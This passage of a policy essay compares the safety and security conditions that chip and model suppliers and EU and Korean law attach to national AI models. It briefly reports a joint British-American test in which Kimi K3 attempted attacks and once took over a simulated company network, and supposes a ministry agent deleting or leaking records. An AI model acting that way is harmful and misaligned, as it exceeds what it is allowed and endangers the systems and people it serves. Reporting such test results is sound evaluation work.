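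A permissive licence does not protect users from what the developer trained into the model or failed to train into it. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its developer, Moonshot, warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. Moonshot advised users to set explicit limits, which is sound advice but leaves all the safety work to the customer.

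### The conditions side by side

A deal that combines chips and models is subject to the conditions on each, so the table covers them separately. Every row lists safety conditions except the last, which lists security conditions.

| | Nvidia chips | Current Nemotron models | OpenAI for Countries | Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | export law, for example on weapons programmes | none in the licence | no mass surveillance, persecution or manipulation | none in the licence |
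| Testing before release | none | none required of the customer | OpenAI reviews each new model | none required of the customer |
| Incident reporting by the customer | no published safety duty | none | no published duty | none |
| Guard models | optional | optional | OpenAI applies its own safeguards | optional |
| Power to suspend | can stop deliveries and support | none after download | can end access at once | none after download |
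| What is public | export rules, but few contracts | weights, licence and much of the training data | principles, but few contracts | weights and licence |
| Security conditions | US licences for some countries | export law | OpenAI approves everyone with access | no access limits in the licence |

None of these suppliers has published a requirement that its national customers report accidents. If a ministry's software agent deleted or leaked records, other governments using the same model might never hear of it.

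### Which public rules reach national models

Public law could fill these gaps, but the strictest rules for general-purpose models depend on training compute, and most national models fall below the thresholds.

The EU's AI Act sets a systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The developer of a model above it must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is comparably capable. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its enforcement decree applies the main safety duties only to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

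| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold | Share of the Korean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S (Germany) | 5.1 × 10^23 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | 0.7% |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 2 × 10^24 | 20% | 2% |
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | about 1.2 × 10^25 | about 120% | about 12% |
| Grok 4 (United States) | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000% | 500% |

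Droste and colleagues also give a higher count of Soofi S's active parameters, 3.6 billion, which includes the tables that convert tokens into numbers. Even by that count, the model's training compute is one-seventeenth of the EU threshold. If its larger successor has three times as many active parameters and is trained on as much text, training it will take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15% of the threshold.

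Some of the law still applies to Soofi S. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, and the developer of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The consortium's inventory already goes well beyond such a summary.

Adapted models raise a harder problem because, under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Large 4, that would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens takes only 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about one-seventieth of that amount, so a national laboratory could change the model's behaviour considerably while the duties stayed with Mistral. The duties would also stay with the original developer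 of a Chinese model above the threshold, and European regulators may find it harder to enforce the rules against a developer in Beijing than against one in Paris.

The other countries rely on softer rules. Japan's AI law of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice but sets no penalties. India has relied on its information-technology law and on voluntary guidelines it published in November 2025. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have data-protection laws and ethical principles for AI rather than a general AI statute. Their laws on online speech probably affect what a chatbot may say there more than any safety rule.

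Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore have each set up a national AI safety institute. It is unclear how regularly these institutes test their own countries' models before release. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a detailed test of Kimi K3, a strong, freely available foreign model. Testing a domestic model would be easier in one respect, because the developer is nearby and often depends on public money. South Korea's government could have made a safety test a condition for the GPUs it lends to the teams in its contest, as it did with benchmark scores.

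### Should suppliers set the conditions?

Supporters can argue that supplier conditions spread safety norms faster than law does. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models only began in August 2025. OpenAI can change the rules for its hosted models in a day, in both Tallinn and Abu Dhabi. Nvidia's chips run most national models, so one clause in its contracts would reach developers in dozens of countries.

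The history of Nvidia's licences counts against this argument. By December 2025, Nvidia had dropped the guardrail clause from Nemotron's licence, while its Chinese rivals were giving away strong models without such a clause. A condition on a free product gives developers a reason to choose another free product. Conditions last longer where the customer has no good substitute or the supplier hosts the model. But a government that wanted to carry out mass surveillance, which OpenAI bans, could buy GPUs and run an open model, so the ban mainly restrains governments that value ChatGPT more than surveillance.

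The opposite objection is that such conditions impose one country's values and weaken sovereignty. Yew and colleagues warn that companies selling sovereign AI can define sovereignty on their own terms. Their example is Dokdo, a group of islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership as disputed, which contradicts South Korea's official position, and the answer encouraged efforts to build Korean models. OpenAI's rule on facts would probably keep a localised ChatGPT from simply adopting the official view, so a government that insists on that view would need its own model. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the government is correcting a foreign bias or suppressing an inconvenient fact. A supplier in California is poorly placed to judge every such case.

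OpenAI's guiding principles strengthen the objection because they include maintaining "the world’s most advanced AI infrastructure in America", an aim that partner countries have no reason to share. But the objection is weaker against bans on persecution or weapons of mass destruction, which few governments would openly oppose. It hardly applies to current Nemotron models, whose licence imposes no values. The supplier's ability to withdraw the service is a more serious threat to sovereignty, and a country can have safety rules without giving a supplier that power. A domestic regulator could require testing and incident reports for a model that runs on domestic machines, starting from OpenAI's rules or its own.

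Another view is that models below the frontier need few conditions, and the compute thresholds roughly reflect it. That view is reasonable for Soofi S, a small model that anyone could replace with a stronger free one. Requiring the consortium to run a frontier laboratory's full range of tests would take staff and money from a small public project for little benefit.

Kimi K3 shows a limit of this reasoning. In July 2026 it was behind the best closed models, which reached the most severe stage of attack in about twenty of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while K3 never did. Yet K3 once took over a simulated company network from start to finish. The closed models ran with their safeguards off, so the comparison exaggerates what an ordinary customer could do with them, but K3's own result is still worrying. A country that adapts such a model should test it for dangerous abilities even if the adaptation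 took very little compute.

Limits on use matter even for a model far below the frontier, which can still sort citizens' messages by political opinion or wrongly refuse a benefit claim. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too little attention to how organisations deploy models, compared with the terms on which developers release them. For most national models, a public list of the ministry's uses and of what has gone wrong would protect people better than a test of whether the model could help someone make bioweapons.
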